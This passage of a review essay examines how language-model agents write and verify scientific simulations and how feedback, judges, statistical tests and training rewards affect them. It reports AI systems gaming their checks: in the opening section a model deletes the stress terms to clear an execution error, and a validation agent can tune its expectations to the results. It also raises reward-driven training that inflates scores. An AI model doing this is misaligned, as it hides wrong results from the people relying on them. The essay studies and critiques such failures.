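After execution-only repair, about half of the files that ran solved the wrong problem. Equation-level feedback reduced this to about a third. The standard for running is weak, because a file counts as having run if MOOSE starts solving before the first error or shows no error within two seconds.

Execution-only repair does badly partly because deleting a faulty block is an easy way to stop an error. In one elasticity case, a block referred to a material property that the file never defined. The language model removed the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero.

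Some of the improvement comes from having the model list the intended physics before it writes the files. In a separate comparison without the program that fills in details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 when it wrote files directly, 0.800 when it made the list first, and 0.816 when it also received the mismatch reports, so most of its gain came from the list. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.599, 0.668 and 0.782 in the same three conditions, so the reports helped it more than the list did.

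Claude Sonnet 4.6's files scored 0.92 for having the right terms under equation-level feedback, up from 0.74 under execution-only repair, but their score for coefficients fell from 0.75 to 0.63. Coefficient scores also fell for the other two models.

Many files remain wrong partly because the feedback loop compares them with the language model's own list, which may contain errors. Song and colleagues found that better lists were associated with better files. But giving GPT-5.4's lists to DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its average score only from 0.765 to 0.772, so errors in writing the file must matter as well.

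The score also does not cover the quality of the mesh (the small cells into which the simulator divides an object), whether the solver converges, numerical error, or agreement with measurements, so a simulation with a high score can still be wrong. The score can miss coefficients that a file sets indirectly, through a chain of material definitions. Among the flawed first drafts, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these drafts had an average score of 0.94.

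A supplementary check of material properties was possible for 176 of 220 outputs. Of these, 32 had a high structural score but a poor match on materials, so some of the files that MooseBench counts as good may still give badly wrong answers.

### Reading for a violation and testing for one

A language model can also check structural constraints by reading a model's code. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, compared a language model's verdicts with the results of fixed code. A constitutive model predicts the stress in a material from its deformation. A Creator agent writes a small neural network for rubber, brain tissue or pig skin, and an Inspector agent reads the program and judges whether it satisfies nine constraints. Several of the constraints concern strain energy, the energy a material stores when deformed.

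| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | Deforming and releasing the material creates or destroys no energy |
| Stress symmetry | Internal forces obey the balance of angular momentum |
| Objectivity | Rotating the deformed sample leaves its energy unchanged |
| Material symmetry | The energy respects the material's own symmetries, such as those around its fibres |
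| Polyconvexity | The energy function has a mathematical form that keeps the material stable |
| Growth | The energy becomes infinite as the volume approaches zero or infinity |
| Energy normalisation | The undeformed material stores no energy |
| Stress normalisation | The undeformed material has no stress |
| Non-negative energy | No deformation gives a negative energy |

If the Inspector reports a violation, the system returns the program to the Creator with the Inspector's reasons. Otherwise, it exports the program. Tacke and colleagues then checked the Inspector's verdicts independently by running every exported model through separate numerical tests. To test thermodynamic consistency, for instance, the code takes the model through a series of deformations that ends where it began and checks that the net work is close to zero. This is similar to checking an epidemic model by adding up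 its compartments.

Two of the nine tests are weaker than their names suggest. The growth test always passes because the materials are modeled as incompressible, so their volume never changes. The polyconvexity test checks ellipticity instead, a weaker condition that polyconvexity implies.

The researchers tried each system with two language models, and in some runs they gave the Inspector access to the numerical tests. The table shows the share of exported models that passed every test.

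| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | Inspector with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

With Kimi K2.5, 63% of the scientific models that the Inspector rejected violated a constraint, but so did 40% of those it approved.

The rise from 90% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. Of the models its Inspector rejected, 97% satisfied all the constraints, and only one of the rejected models that the researchers kept for analysis had a real fault, so detecting violations can explain little of the rise. The extra revisions may have improved some models anyway, or the rise may be due to chance. It amounts to six models out of 120 (10 runs on each of four datasets, with three exported models per run).

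Tacke and colleagues regard the false alarms as a desirable kind of caution. Most concerned ellipticity, which is hard to judge by reading because the reader has to work out how the energy function curves in every relevant direction at every deformation. The test code calculates the curvature for 40,000 pairs of directions at each deformation it samples.

The Inspector had access to the tests but did not always run them. It was told to call a test only when unsure. Claude Opus 4.7 usually called one or two, and was sometimes confident that a scientific model met a constraint it violated. Kimi K2.5 tended to call all of them or none. As a result, 7% and 17% of the exported models, respectively, failed tests that the Inspector could have run.

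A system that ran the tests on every model and blocked any that failed would have stopped all of these. The researchers chose not to build one because they wanted to measure what the language models understood. Running the code every time is better for anyone who wants a reliable model.

Even so, passing the numerical tests does not prove that a model always satisfies the constraints. The code tests a limited number of deformations, about 35 for most constraints on rubber and brain tissue, and reports a pass if it finds no violation. Tacke and colleagues argue that mistakes in smooth functions usually affect whole regions, so a broad sample is unlikely to miss them. That argument is weaker for programs with sudden switches. The epidemic simulator with the mishandled cap on infections, described earlier, conserves its population in every run that stays below the cap. Ruling out such errors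 for all inputs would take a machine-checked proof.

### When the rules are wrong

A structural PASS means that the checker found none of the faults on its list. If the checker is exact, those faults are absent from the code or runs it examined. Whether or not the checker is exact, the verdict depends on a specification that may be wrong or incomplete.

Language models can help write that specification. *Model input verification of large scale simulations* (Neykova and Groen, 2025) presents FabGuard, a set of tools that checks a simulation's input files with fixed code. Its rules can require, for example, that no population is negative and that the populations of all locations add up to the right total. In a case study on migration, language models correctly inferred 22 of the 23 rules the developers had written. The models also found errors in existing rules and proposed valid new ones.

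This use of a language model avoids much of the Inspector's unreliability. The model proposes a rule once, an expert can read it, and the code applies it the same way to every file. FabGuard checked 300 files in 140 seconds. But a rule can be too loose. Neykova and Groen mention developers who accidentally enter the coordinates of a town with the same name in another country. A rule would catch this mistake if it limited locations to the right country, but not if it accepted any valid latitude and longitude.

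Experts can also disagree about a rule or contradict themselves. Datta and colleagues call an arrow from V to E (vaccinated people becoming infected) invalid in one part of their paper, but omit it from their list of forbidden arrows. In their main case study, the scenarios that recommend boosters assume a vaccine that is 65% effective, so some vaccinated people should catch the disease. A checker that forbade the arrow would reject a model that represented these infections directly, but accept one that moved everyone who had a booster into V and gave them perfect protection until their immunity waned.

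## What can a plausibility check establish?

A plausibility check is a judgement of whether a model's results look realistic and match the scenario they are meant to represent. In EpiAgent, the validation agent makes this judgement.

### Six scenarios in the expected order

For each of the six COVID-19 scenarios, the validation agent writes down how the results should compare with those of the other scenarios, notes what the simulator produced, and decides whether the output is consistent with the expectation. Datta and colleagues publish one of these assessments.

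| Scenario | Boosters recommended for | Immune escape per year | Expected result | Peak infections | Deaths | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | 20% | Moderate peak and deaths | 18.2 | 0.21 | Yes |
| B | Nobody | 50% | Higher peak and deaths | 39.4 | 0.49 | Yes |
| C | High-risk groups | 20% | Lower than A | 9.2 | 0.13 | Yes |
| D | High-risk groups | 50% | Higher than C, lower than B | 24.5 | 0.31 | Yes |
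| E | Everyone eligible | 20% | Lowest peak and deaths | 3.7 | 0.065 | Yes |
| F | Everyone eligible | 50% | Higher than E, lower than B and D | 9.2 | 0.14 | Yes |

The sample gives no units for infections or deaths. The expectation for scenario A is "moderate", which hardly any number would contradict, and the other expectations concern only order. The pseudocode, too, checks only direction, flagging a contradiction when a change goes a different way from the one the scenario implies. A simulator would pass whether boosters prevented 1% of deaths or 90%.

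Checking the order is still worthwhile because it would reveal scenario collapse, a sign error that makes boosters raise infections, or a program that mixes up two scenarios. Of the 720 ways to rank six scenarios, only five meet all the expectations in the table, so a simulator with arbitrary results would almost certainly fail. But any simulator in which boosters do some good and immune escape does some harm will produce one of those five. The check therefore mainly confirms that the program applies both effects in the right direction, which is closer to verification than to validation.

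The size of the effects is a separate question. Eight teams of human modellers projected the same six scenarios for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* (Jung, Loo and colleagues, 2024) combines their results.

| Change in deaths | EpiAgent sample | Hub teams combined |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters for high-risk groups, 50% immune escape | −37% | −13% |
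| Boosters for everyone eligible, 50% immune escape | −71% | −20% |
| Immune escape of 50% instead of 20%, no boosters | +133% | +27% |

The two sets of projections agree on direction in every row, so both would pass the order check. They disagree on how scenario F compares with scenario A, for which the validation agent stated no expectation. In the EpiAgent sample, F has a third fewer deaths than A, so boosters for everyone more than offset faster immune escape. In the Hub's central estimates, F has slightly more deaths than A in both years, although the uncertainty is wide.

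The Hub's figures are projections too. Real events came closest to scenario F, and Jung and colleagues found that hospitalisations up to December 2023 matched the combined projection fairly well, apart from a gap in September and October. Nobody observed scenario B, so nobody can directly measure how many deaths the boosters prevented. Even so, the difference between 20% and 71% is a good reason to examine the simulator, and the six "Yes" verdicts do not reveal that difference.

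One possible cause is the lack of seasonality. The Hub required every team to include it, but the sample lists "no seasonality" among the assumptions of EpiAgent's simulator. The scenario table that Datta and colleagues reproduce does not mention the requirement, so the validation agent may not have had that information.

### An agent that sets its own test

The validation agent both states the expectations and judges whether the results meet them. If it is wrong about immune escape, it will predict the wrong pattern and approve a simulator that makes the same mistake. It may also adjust its expectations to fit the results, since the published design doesn't require it to write them down before seeing the results.

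The agent's remarks on scenario B show how narrow the final question is. The agent noted that the fitting error was higher there and suggested that the simulator might treat immune escape too simply, but it still marked the scenario as consistent because deaths were higher than in scenario A.

A judge with a reasonable expectation can also reject a good model. For example, a booster campaign that prevents many infections in the first winter may leave more people susceptible in the second. A correct simulator might then show a higher second peak with boosters than without them, and a judge that expects boosters to lower every peak would call this an error.

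*AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system that runs simulations in MOOSE, takes its requirements from physics instead. One agent checks whether the simulation ran. Another, the Skeptic, applies tests that any result consistent with the physical laws for its equations must pass, and links each failure to a likely cause. This makes clear in advance which results would count against a run. However, these tests are structural checks, and epidemiology has no law that fixes how many deaths a booster campaign should prevent.

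### Six gaps and a verdict of VALID

EpiAgent's check of the flow graph involves a similar judgement. The verdict mentioned in the previous section lists six gaps and gives a reason for tolerating each one.

| Missing from the graph | Reason for accepting the gap |
|---|---|
| Combined immunity from infection and vaccination | The scenarios leave this choice to the modellers |
| Infections among vaccinated people | The infection rate could account for them, and the simplification is common |
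| Booster dates and declining vaccine protection | The parameter values probably handle them |
| Age groups outside the vaccinated compartments | The scenarios focus on vaccination by age |
| People in hospital | A separate step may calculate hospitalisations |
| Separate virus variants | The scenario instructions do not call for them |

Some of these reasons are sound, but those for vaccinated infections, booster dates and hospitalisations are guesses about code that does not exist yet. The pseudocode does not list these guesses as requirements for the agent that writes the simulator. The skeleton that Datta and colleagues publish returns only infections and deaths, not the required hospitalisations. A few lines of code could check whether the output includes hospitalisations.

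The graph's omission of infections among vaccinated people could change the results substantially. Unless the code corrects for it, boosters protect perfectly until immunity wanes, as described in the previous section. This would exaggerate the benefit of boosters, and the EpiAgent sample does show a larger benefit than the Hub. However, the published samples do not show whether the simulator behind that result was built from this graph.

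The language model was good at finding gaps here but weak at turning them into a verdict, because it had no rule for which gaps should disqualify a graph. An epidemiologist would find the list of gaps more useful than the word VALID.

### A wrong model with the right curves

Datta and colleagues sort their examples into three groups: a correct graph with a correct result, a wrong graph with a wrong result, and a wrong graph with a result that looks correct. A judge that reads only the projections is unlikely to detect the errors in the last group. A model with the right graph but the wrong rates can also produce a result that looks correct.

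Suppose the true SEIR rates per day are β = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. On average, people become infectious after five days and stay infectious for ten. A language model swaps σ and γ, so people in its SEIR model become infectious after ten days and stay infectious for five. Calibration then raises β to 1.0 to fit the data.

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equations for E and I become

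dE/dt = βI − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

Once both compartments grow at the same rate r, dE/dt equals rE and dI/dt equals rI. Substituting these and rearranging gives

(r + σ)E = βI

(r + γ)I = σE

Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling E and I gives the growth equation used earlier:

(r + σ)(r + γ) = σβ

Swapping σ and γ leaves the left side unchanged. The right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the true model and 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 in the wrong one. Both models therefore have r² + 0.3r − 0.08 = 0, which gives growth of 0.17 per day, or a doubling about every four days. The basic reproduction number, β/γ, is 5 in both.

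The two models can match throughout the epidemic, not only during early growth. Suppose the wrong model starts with half as many infectious people as the true one and puts the other half in the exposed compartment. The models then produce the same number of new infections and recoveries every day. The wrong model always has half as many infectious people, but each of them infects others at twice the rate. If a fixed share of the people leaving the infectious compartment die, the death curves are identical too.

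The models differ once somebody intervenes. If isolation removes infectious people at an extra rate of 0.1 per day, the reproduction number becomes β/(γ + 0.1):

| | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number without isolation | 5 | 5 |
| Reproduction number with isolation at 0.1 per day | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Isolation rate needed to bring the number down to 1 | 0.4 per day | 0.8 per day |

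Isolation works better in the true model because people stay infectious for longer, so isolating them early prevents more infections. Isolation reduces infections in both models, so both would pass a check on the direction of the effect.

A judge that reads the fitted rates as well as the curves could do better. If the scenario names a well-studied disease, a language model may know that ten days is too long between being infected and becoming infectious, but for a new disease that knowledge may not exist.

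### Can a model of a natural system be proved right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that no amount of agreement with data can prove such a model true. They use "verification" to mean establishing truth, which is much stricter than checking that a program matches its specification.

They start from the claim that people can prove statements only within closed systems, such as mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed. A model of groundwater or climate is not closed, because modellers know its inputs only partly, average over fine detail, and rely on measurements that themselves involve assumptions. If a prediction fails, modellers may find it hard to tell whether the main idea or one of these assumptions is at fault.

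A model can make a successful prediction without being true, because more than one model can give the same output and errors can cancel. Concluding from the prediction that the model is true would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the author at home does not show that it is raining, because the author may have stayed in for another reason.

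They accept that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially when numerous and varied. But they doubt the usual practice of fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The model usually does badly on the test, so the modeller adjusts it again, and the test data have then been used for calibration too.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares their concern about overconfidence but focuses on whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in testing whether the whole model is true. A model is adequate for a purpose if particular users, applying it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve their goal. A storm surge model could be adequate for predicting whether the sea will exceed a dangerous level in the next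 48 hours, even if it simplifies the physics.

On this view, the model with swapped rates is adequate for projecting deaths if nothing changes, but not for deciding how much isolation is needed. Parker adds that a purpose can include getting the answer for roughly the right reasons. The swapped model would not meet that condition even when its projections are accurate.

This is the more useful standard for models that guide decisions, and it is consistent with Sargent's advice to validate a model separately for each question. It does not remove the difficulty that Oreskes and colleagues identified. EpiAgent's purpose is to compare policies, at most one of which will be carried out, so a good fit to past deaths is only weak evidence that it serves that purpose.

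### Tests that a model could fail

Later data can test a scenario projection only if the scenario roughly came true. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) separated errors in the scenarios from errors in the models. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant, then kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to what happened.

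If the models' 95% intervals had been well calibrated, they would have contained 95% of the observed case counts. The median individual model's intervals contained only 40%, and the combined projection's contained 79%. Experienced teams built these models and the Hub ran quality checks on the projections, so even results that look sensible to experts can be badly overconfident.

Held-out infections and deaths would not expose the swapped rates, because the two models agree on both. Data from a period of isolation could expose them, but only if the isolation rate were measured separately. With isolation at 0.1 per day, infections double about every 6.0 days in the true model and every 5.3 days in the wrong one. If the isolation rate is instead fitted during calibration, a value of about 0.15 per day makes the wrong model fit again.

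A trusted reference allows a more exact comparison. Bamber and Wong (2026), in *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, asked Qwen3.6-27B to simulate a beam of electrons hitting a thin piece of silicon. They compared the energy the electrons left in the silicon with the results of a reference simulation, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 simulated electrons in each distribution, a gap of about 0.7 percentage points fails the test at the 1% significance level they used.

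| Outcome | Runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Passed the test | 21 |
| Failed the test | 5 |
| Ran but produced no test result | 4 |
| Exhausted the language model's context window | 16 |
| Had unresolved syntax or runtime errors | 4 |

Most of the failures happened before the test. Of the 26 simulations tested, 21 passed. One that failed had the same average energy as the reference, and its spread differed by only about 2%. A judge comparing the two plots would probably have accepted it.

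The 21 passes are weaker evidence than they look. After a failed test, the language model received the result and could try again, up to a limit of five attempts. Bamber and Wong had also used the same prompt and reference while developing the system, so they warn that its success rate may be lower on new tasks. Several runs produced identical files and results. Because the reference was a simulation, the test shows agreement with another program on one quantity, not with a real detector.

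The method also needs an existing reference, so it is good for measuring how often a generator succeeds on solved problems, but it can't check a model of something nobody has modelled before.

### Turning a suspicion into a statistical test

A judge's doubts can still be useful without a reference if code can test them against data. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, divide the work in this way:

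1. A language model reads a description of the data and the program for the scientific model, then proposes features of the data that the model may fail to reproduce.
2. It writes each one as a test statistic, a short function that reduces a dataset to a single number.
3. Code generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model and calculates the statistic for each.
4. Code calculates the same statistic for the real data and finds how often the artificial values are at least as extreme. This share is the p-value.
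5. Code corrects the p-values for the number of statistics tried and keeps only the significant discrepancies.

Suppose a judge suspects that real weekly deaths fluctuate more than an epidemic model allows, and uses the variance of the weekly changes as its statistic. If only three of 1,000 simulated epidemics fluctuate as much as the real one, the p-value is 0.003. If the language model proposed 24 statistics, the correction multiplies this by 24, giving 0.072. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the discrepancy would not count, because one such result in 24 attempts could easily be due to chance.

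Li and colleagues compared CriticAL with a language model that simply read the data and the predictions and looked for discrepancies. They generated data in which radon levels depended on uranium and on the floor of the house, added irrelevant columns for county and soil, and gave both critics a model that left out the floor. CriticAL kept five of its 20 criticisms, and four of those five identified the missing floor. The simpler critic recommended generic extensions, and revisions based on its advice often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones.

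They also tested CriticAL on models known to be right or wrong. It rejected correct models at about the rate set by the significance threshold, so users could choose the false rejection rate in advance, whereas with an ordinary judge they can only measure it afterwards. At the same false rejection rate, CriticAL detected more of the wrong models than standard tests of the mean and variance did.

The language model that proposes CriticAL's statistics does not receive the data or the predictions, and in one case CriticAL gave poor advice on a scientific model that predicted negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative. The method also needs a scientific model that can generate random data. The EpiAgent sample lists "no stochasticity" among its assumptions, so somebody would first have to add a description of how reported infections and deaths vary by chance.

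*auto-psych* (2026) uses CriticAL's method to improve models of human behaviour, and instructs its agent to commit to its statistics before computing them. Requiring EpiAgent's validation agent to commit to its expectations in advance would likewise stop it from fitting them to the results.

*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied statistical checks to probabilistic programs, which describe how data arise by chance. Calibration here means agreement between a program's predicted probabilities and the data, not the fitting of parameters. Nine language models wrote programs from neutral descriptions, and 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the model.

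They then asked the language models to repair the faulty programs. Together, the seven strongest of the nine models succeeded in 84% of 98 cases when given the results of the statistical checks, and in 71% when given a review from a language-model judge that had seen the program and a summary of the data. In a separate benchmark of 200 faulty programs, the checks detected 88% with a correct program for comparison and 62–78% without one.

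Xu and colleagues call one remaining kind of failure "right fit, wrong structure". If two programs predict the same data through different causes, no check on their predictions can distinguish them. For example, no statistic a language model proposed about daily infections and deaths would reveal the swapped rates in the SEIR model. Finding that error would require evidence about something that differs between the correct and swapped models, such as how long people stay infectious.

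## What does performance feedback improve, and what can it spoil?

A failed check is more useful when it leads to a specific change. In EpiAgent, the feedback agent proposes that change. It uses the verdicts, the final fitting error and how the error changed during calibration to list what to alter in the next version.

### Suggestions from EpiAgent

Datta and colleagues publish one such list, with seven suggestions. The most useful is to add seasonality to the infection rate, because the simulator fits late growth and decline poorly. The poor fit pointed to a missing mechanism that the six "Yes" verdicts for plausibility had not revealed.

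Two other suggestions could do harm. One would let the starting conditions vary between states, or at least between scenarios, and perhaps let calibration adjust them. The other would let calibration slightly adjust the multiplier for immune escape. Both would probably reduce the fitting error, but they conflict with EpiAgent's own rules, which require the same starting conditions in every scenario and forbid calibration from changing scenario-specific values. If the scenario with boosters for everyone started with fewer infectious people, it could have fewer deaths for a reason unrelated to boosters. If calibration changed the multiplier, a scenario labelled "50% immune escape" might no longer represent 50%.

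Datta and colleagues say that feedback greatly speeds up convergence towards a valid model. As evidence, they show successive versions that correct structural errors and add features such as waning immunity, but they do not state how many versions the system needed with and without feedback. They report about 20% fewer drafts of the flow graph, but this is the effect of the textbook passages, not of feedback.

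They also acknowledge that later versions are occasionally worse than earlier ones, and attribute this to noise that builds up as the language model keeps rewriting the code. They leave a better stopping rule to future work. Until then, a system could keep every version and return the best one that passed.

### Rereading without new information

An error message or a comparison with data gives the language model information it did not have when it wrote the code, but rereading its own work does not. Asking a second model doesn't necessarily help either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a critique does not become external evidence just because a separate call to a language model produced it.

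Early results on self-correction were mixed. In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a language model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. This greatly improved results on tasks such as writing dialogue, where quality is largely a matter of preference. It barely helped with mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, according to results reproduced in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

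The difficulty persists with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in subjects from mathematics to law. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. The models had four chances to revise, either unaided or with a list of the criteria they had failed.

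| Model | First answer | After revising unaided | After revising with the failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The last column overstates the benefit of feedback because the feedback consisted of the same criteria that determined the final score. In a more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which items it had failed, and its success rate reached 75.8%. The model could find and fix many of its errors when given a list of what to check. When a language model revises an epidemic model, a list of the mechanisms the scenario requires may therefore help more than a general request to look again.

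Rereading can also spoil correct work. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers unaided. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The change in accuracy depends on three quantities:

change = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Here *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong. Two of Zhang's results show why *a* matters so much.

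| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model repaired the same share of its errors as the smaller one and spoiled a much smaller share of its correct answers. Revision still lowered its accuracy because most of its first answers were already correct, which left few errors to repair. At its repair and harm rates, revision stops improving accuracy once about 87% of first answers are correct. The same effect could explain some of EpiAgent's late regressions, since most changes the planner could make to a nearly correct simulator would affect parts that already work.

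Zhang compared five wordings of the request on the reading questions, and average accuracy fell with all of them. More forceful instructions to change the answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A feedback agent that always returns a list of improvements may put similar pressure on the planner.

Unaided revision works better when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to confirm. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 76% to 94% and spoiled no correct solutions. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model repaired 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. By analogy, rereading may help a language model notice a forbidden arrow in a flow graph, but it is less likely to reveal that a rate is wrong.

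Starting again is sometimes better than revising. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, became less accurate as it repeatedly refined its answers, while taking a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved accuracy. Errors in earlier drafts can bias later ones, which is a risk for EpiAgent's planner because it works from the history of previous versions.

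### Acting on correct feedback

Outside feedback can help even when it indicates only whether an answer is right. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), such feedback on the first answer improved accuracy over self-reflection in all five models tested, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. But many wrong answers remained wrong because the feedback didn't indicate how to fix them.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well models use complete and correct feedback. They set writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a word count. After each draft, fixed code listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest of the 19 models, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in only 17.4%. Failing models often repeated an earlier draft exactly.

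A model's ability to use feedback is partly separate from its ability to write a good first draft. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other models the same drafts to revise, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher than the others'. A designer choosing a planner should therefore test both its first drafts and its revisions.

Success on word counts may not carry over to harder tasks. *CCTU* (2026) tested whether models could follow complex rules when using software tools. With detailed feedback on each violation, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

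Feedback also helps models fix some types of error more often than others. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) returned error messages to seven models writing short Python programs. With up to four repair attempts, the share of problems solved rose by 5 to 30 percentage points, mostly in the first two rounds. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The same tests supplied the feedback and the final grade, so some repairs may have passed the tests without being correct in general.

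Many of the worst errors in scientific models produce no error message. The equation-level feedback for MOOSE described earlier reports missing or wrong terms even when the file runs.

### A reviewer that reads the results

*Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) combines outside information with a language model's comments. The system writes programs that solve numerical problems, such as computing the flow of a fluid through a channel. A Consultant agent expands the problem description and proposes methods, and a Programmer writes and runs the code. A Reviewer then reads the code with its results or error messages and suggests changes. For differential equations, the Reviewer does not receive the reference solutions used for scoring.

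They ran the system repeatedly on six types of differential equation. The table shows the share of programs that ran successfully before review and after two rounds of review.

| Programmer | Before review | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 84% |

Cheng and colleagues counted a program as successful if it finished and returned numbers rather than undefined values, so a successful program could still produce the wrong solution. They measured accuracy separately. For flow in a closed cavity, the average error of GPT-4.1-mini's successful programs fell from 42% to 5.7%. For the flow of gas after a barrier between high and low pressure disappears, all three models had slightly higher average errors after the second round of review than after the first. DeepSeek R1's average error fell from 17% to 4.4% after the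 first round, then rose to 4.6% after the second.

These averages cover only the programs that ran, so a newly working but inaccurate program can raise the average without any other program getting worse. Unnecessary revision could also raise it. Re4 can normally stop when the Reviewer accepts a program, but for this comparison Cheng and colleagues always ran both rounds.

Some repairs were substantial. One of DeepSeek R1's programs for flow in a channel treated opposite edges as neighbours when calculating how the flow changed from point to point. Later versions used separate formulas at the edges. In a harder task, flow past a cylinder, GPT-5-mini never produced a working program on its own. It succeeded in one of 11 runs with the Consultant, five of 11 after one review and six of 11 after two.

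It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the Reviewer's judgement. The Programmer also receives the results of running its code, and Cheng and colleagues did not test a version that returned those results without the Reviewer's comments. Since Arimbur found large gains from error messages alone, a designer would need that comparison to decide whether to add a reviewer.

### Verdicts as training rewards

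Feedback can also change the language model itself. Xue, He and colleagues (*OceanCoder*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write programs for OrcaFlex, which simulates mooring lines, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. They first trained it on 12,000 verified examples, then had it write new programs and used an automatic verifier's verdicts as rewards for further training.

The verifier compares the saved OrcaFlex model with the specification, confirms that every required analysis finished, and recalculates the reported results where possible before comparing them with reference values. To test it, Xue and colleagues inspected 100 programs by hand and found 48 valid and 52 invalid.

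| Check | Invalid programs accepted | Valid programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Execution only | 22 of 52 | 0 of 48 |
| Execution and model inputs | 6 of 52 | 0 of 48 |
| Direct comparison of raw outputs | 0 of 52 | 13 of 48 |
| Full verifier | 0 of 52 | 0 of 48 |

Execution alone therefore had a false acceptance rate of 42%. Sixteen of the 22 programs it wrongly accepted built the wrong physical model. Some used a line 55 mm thick instead of 70 mm. The other six built the right model but reported the wrong result, such as a force of +607 kN instead of −607 kN. Comparing raw outputs caught these errors but also rejected valid programs over harmless differences, such as labels or a direction of 0° written as 360°. The full verifier allows for such differences and made no mistakes in the 52 cases tested, though its true error rate may still be above zero.

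For training, Xue and colleagues turned the verdicts into four rewards:

- 0 if the code failed basic checks of format, syntax or safety
- 0.1 if it passed those checks but did not run or deliver usable files
- 0.4 if it ran and delivered the files but failed the engineering checks
- 1 if it passed everything

The model wrote four programs for each task. Training made programs that scored above the average of the four more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. If the rewards were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the average would be 0.225, and the model would learn to favour the two programs that ran. With all-or-nothing rewards, all four would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

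Xue and colleagues tested each version on 665 new tasks, with one attempt per task and no feedback.

| Version | Programs that ran | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.2% | 46.8% |
| All-or-nothing rewards | 67.4% | 46.5% |
| Graded rewards | 70.5% | 51.4% |

Programs that ran but were wrong fell from 22.4% of tasks before reward training to 19.1% after training with graded rewards, even though the graded rewards gave them some credit. Fully accepted programs still received a much larger reward than those that only ran.

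Feedback mostly made the model more reliable at routines it had already learned. Success rose from 80.8% to 88.8% on familiar tasks with new values, such as a different water depth, but only from 10.7% to 11.3% on tasks that changed the structure and from 1.8% to 3.5% on realistic engineering scenarios.

The benchmark also used the same acceptance criteria as the rewards. If the verifier consistently missed some kind of error, training could make that error more common while the benchmark score went up. Xue and colleagues note that false acceptances would reward incorrect programs. Their audit cannot rule out such an increase in errors because it examined programs written before reward training. Auditing programs written afterwards would be a stronger test.

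### Why the best score is too good

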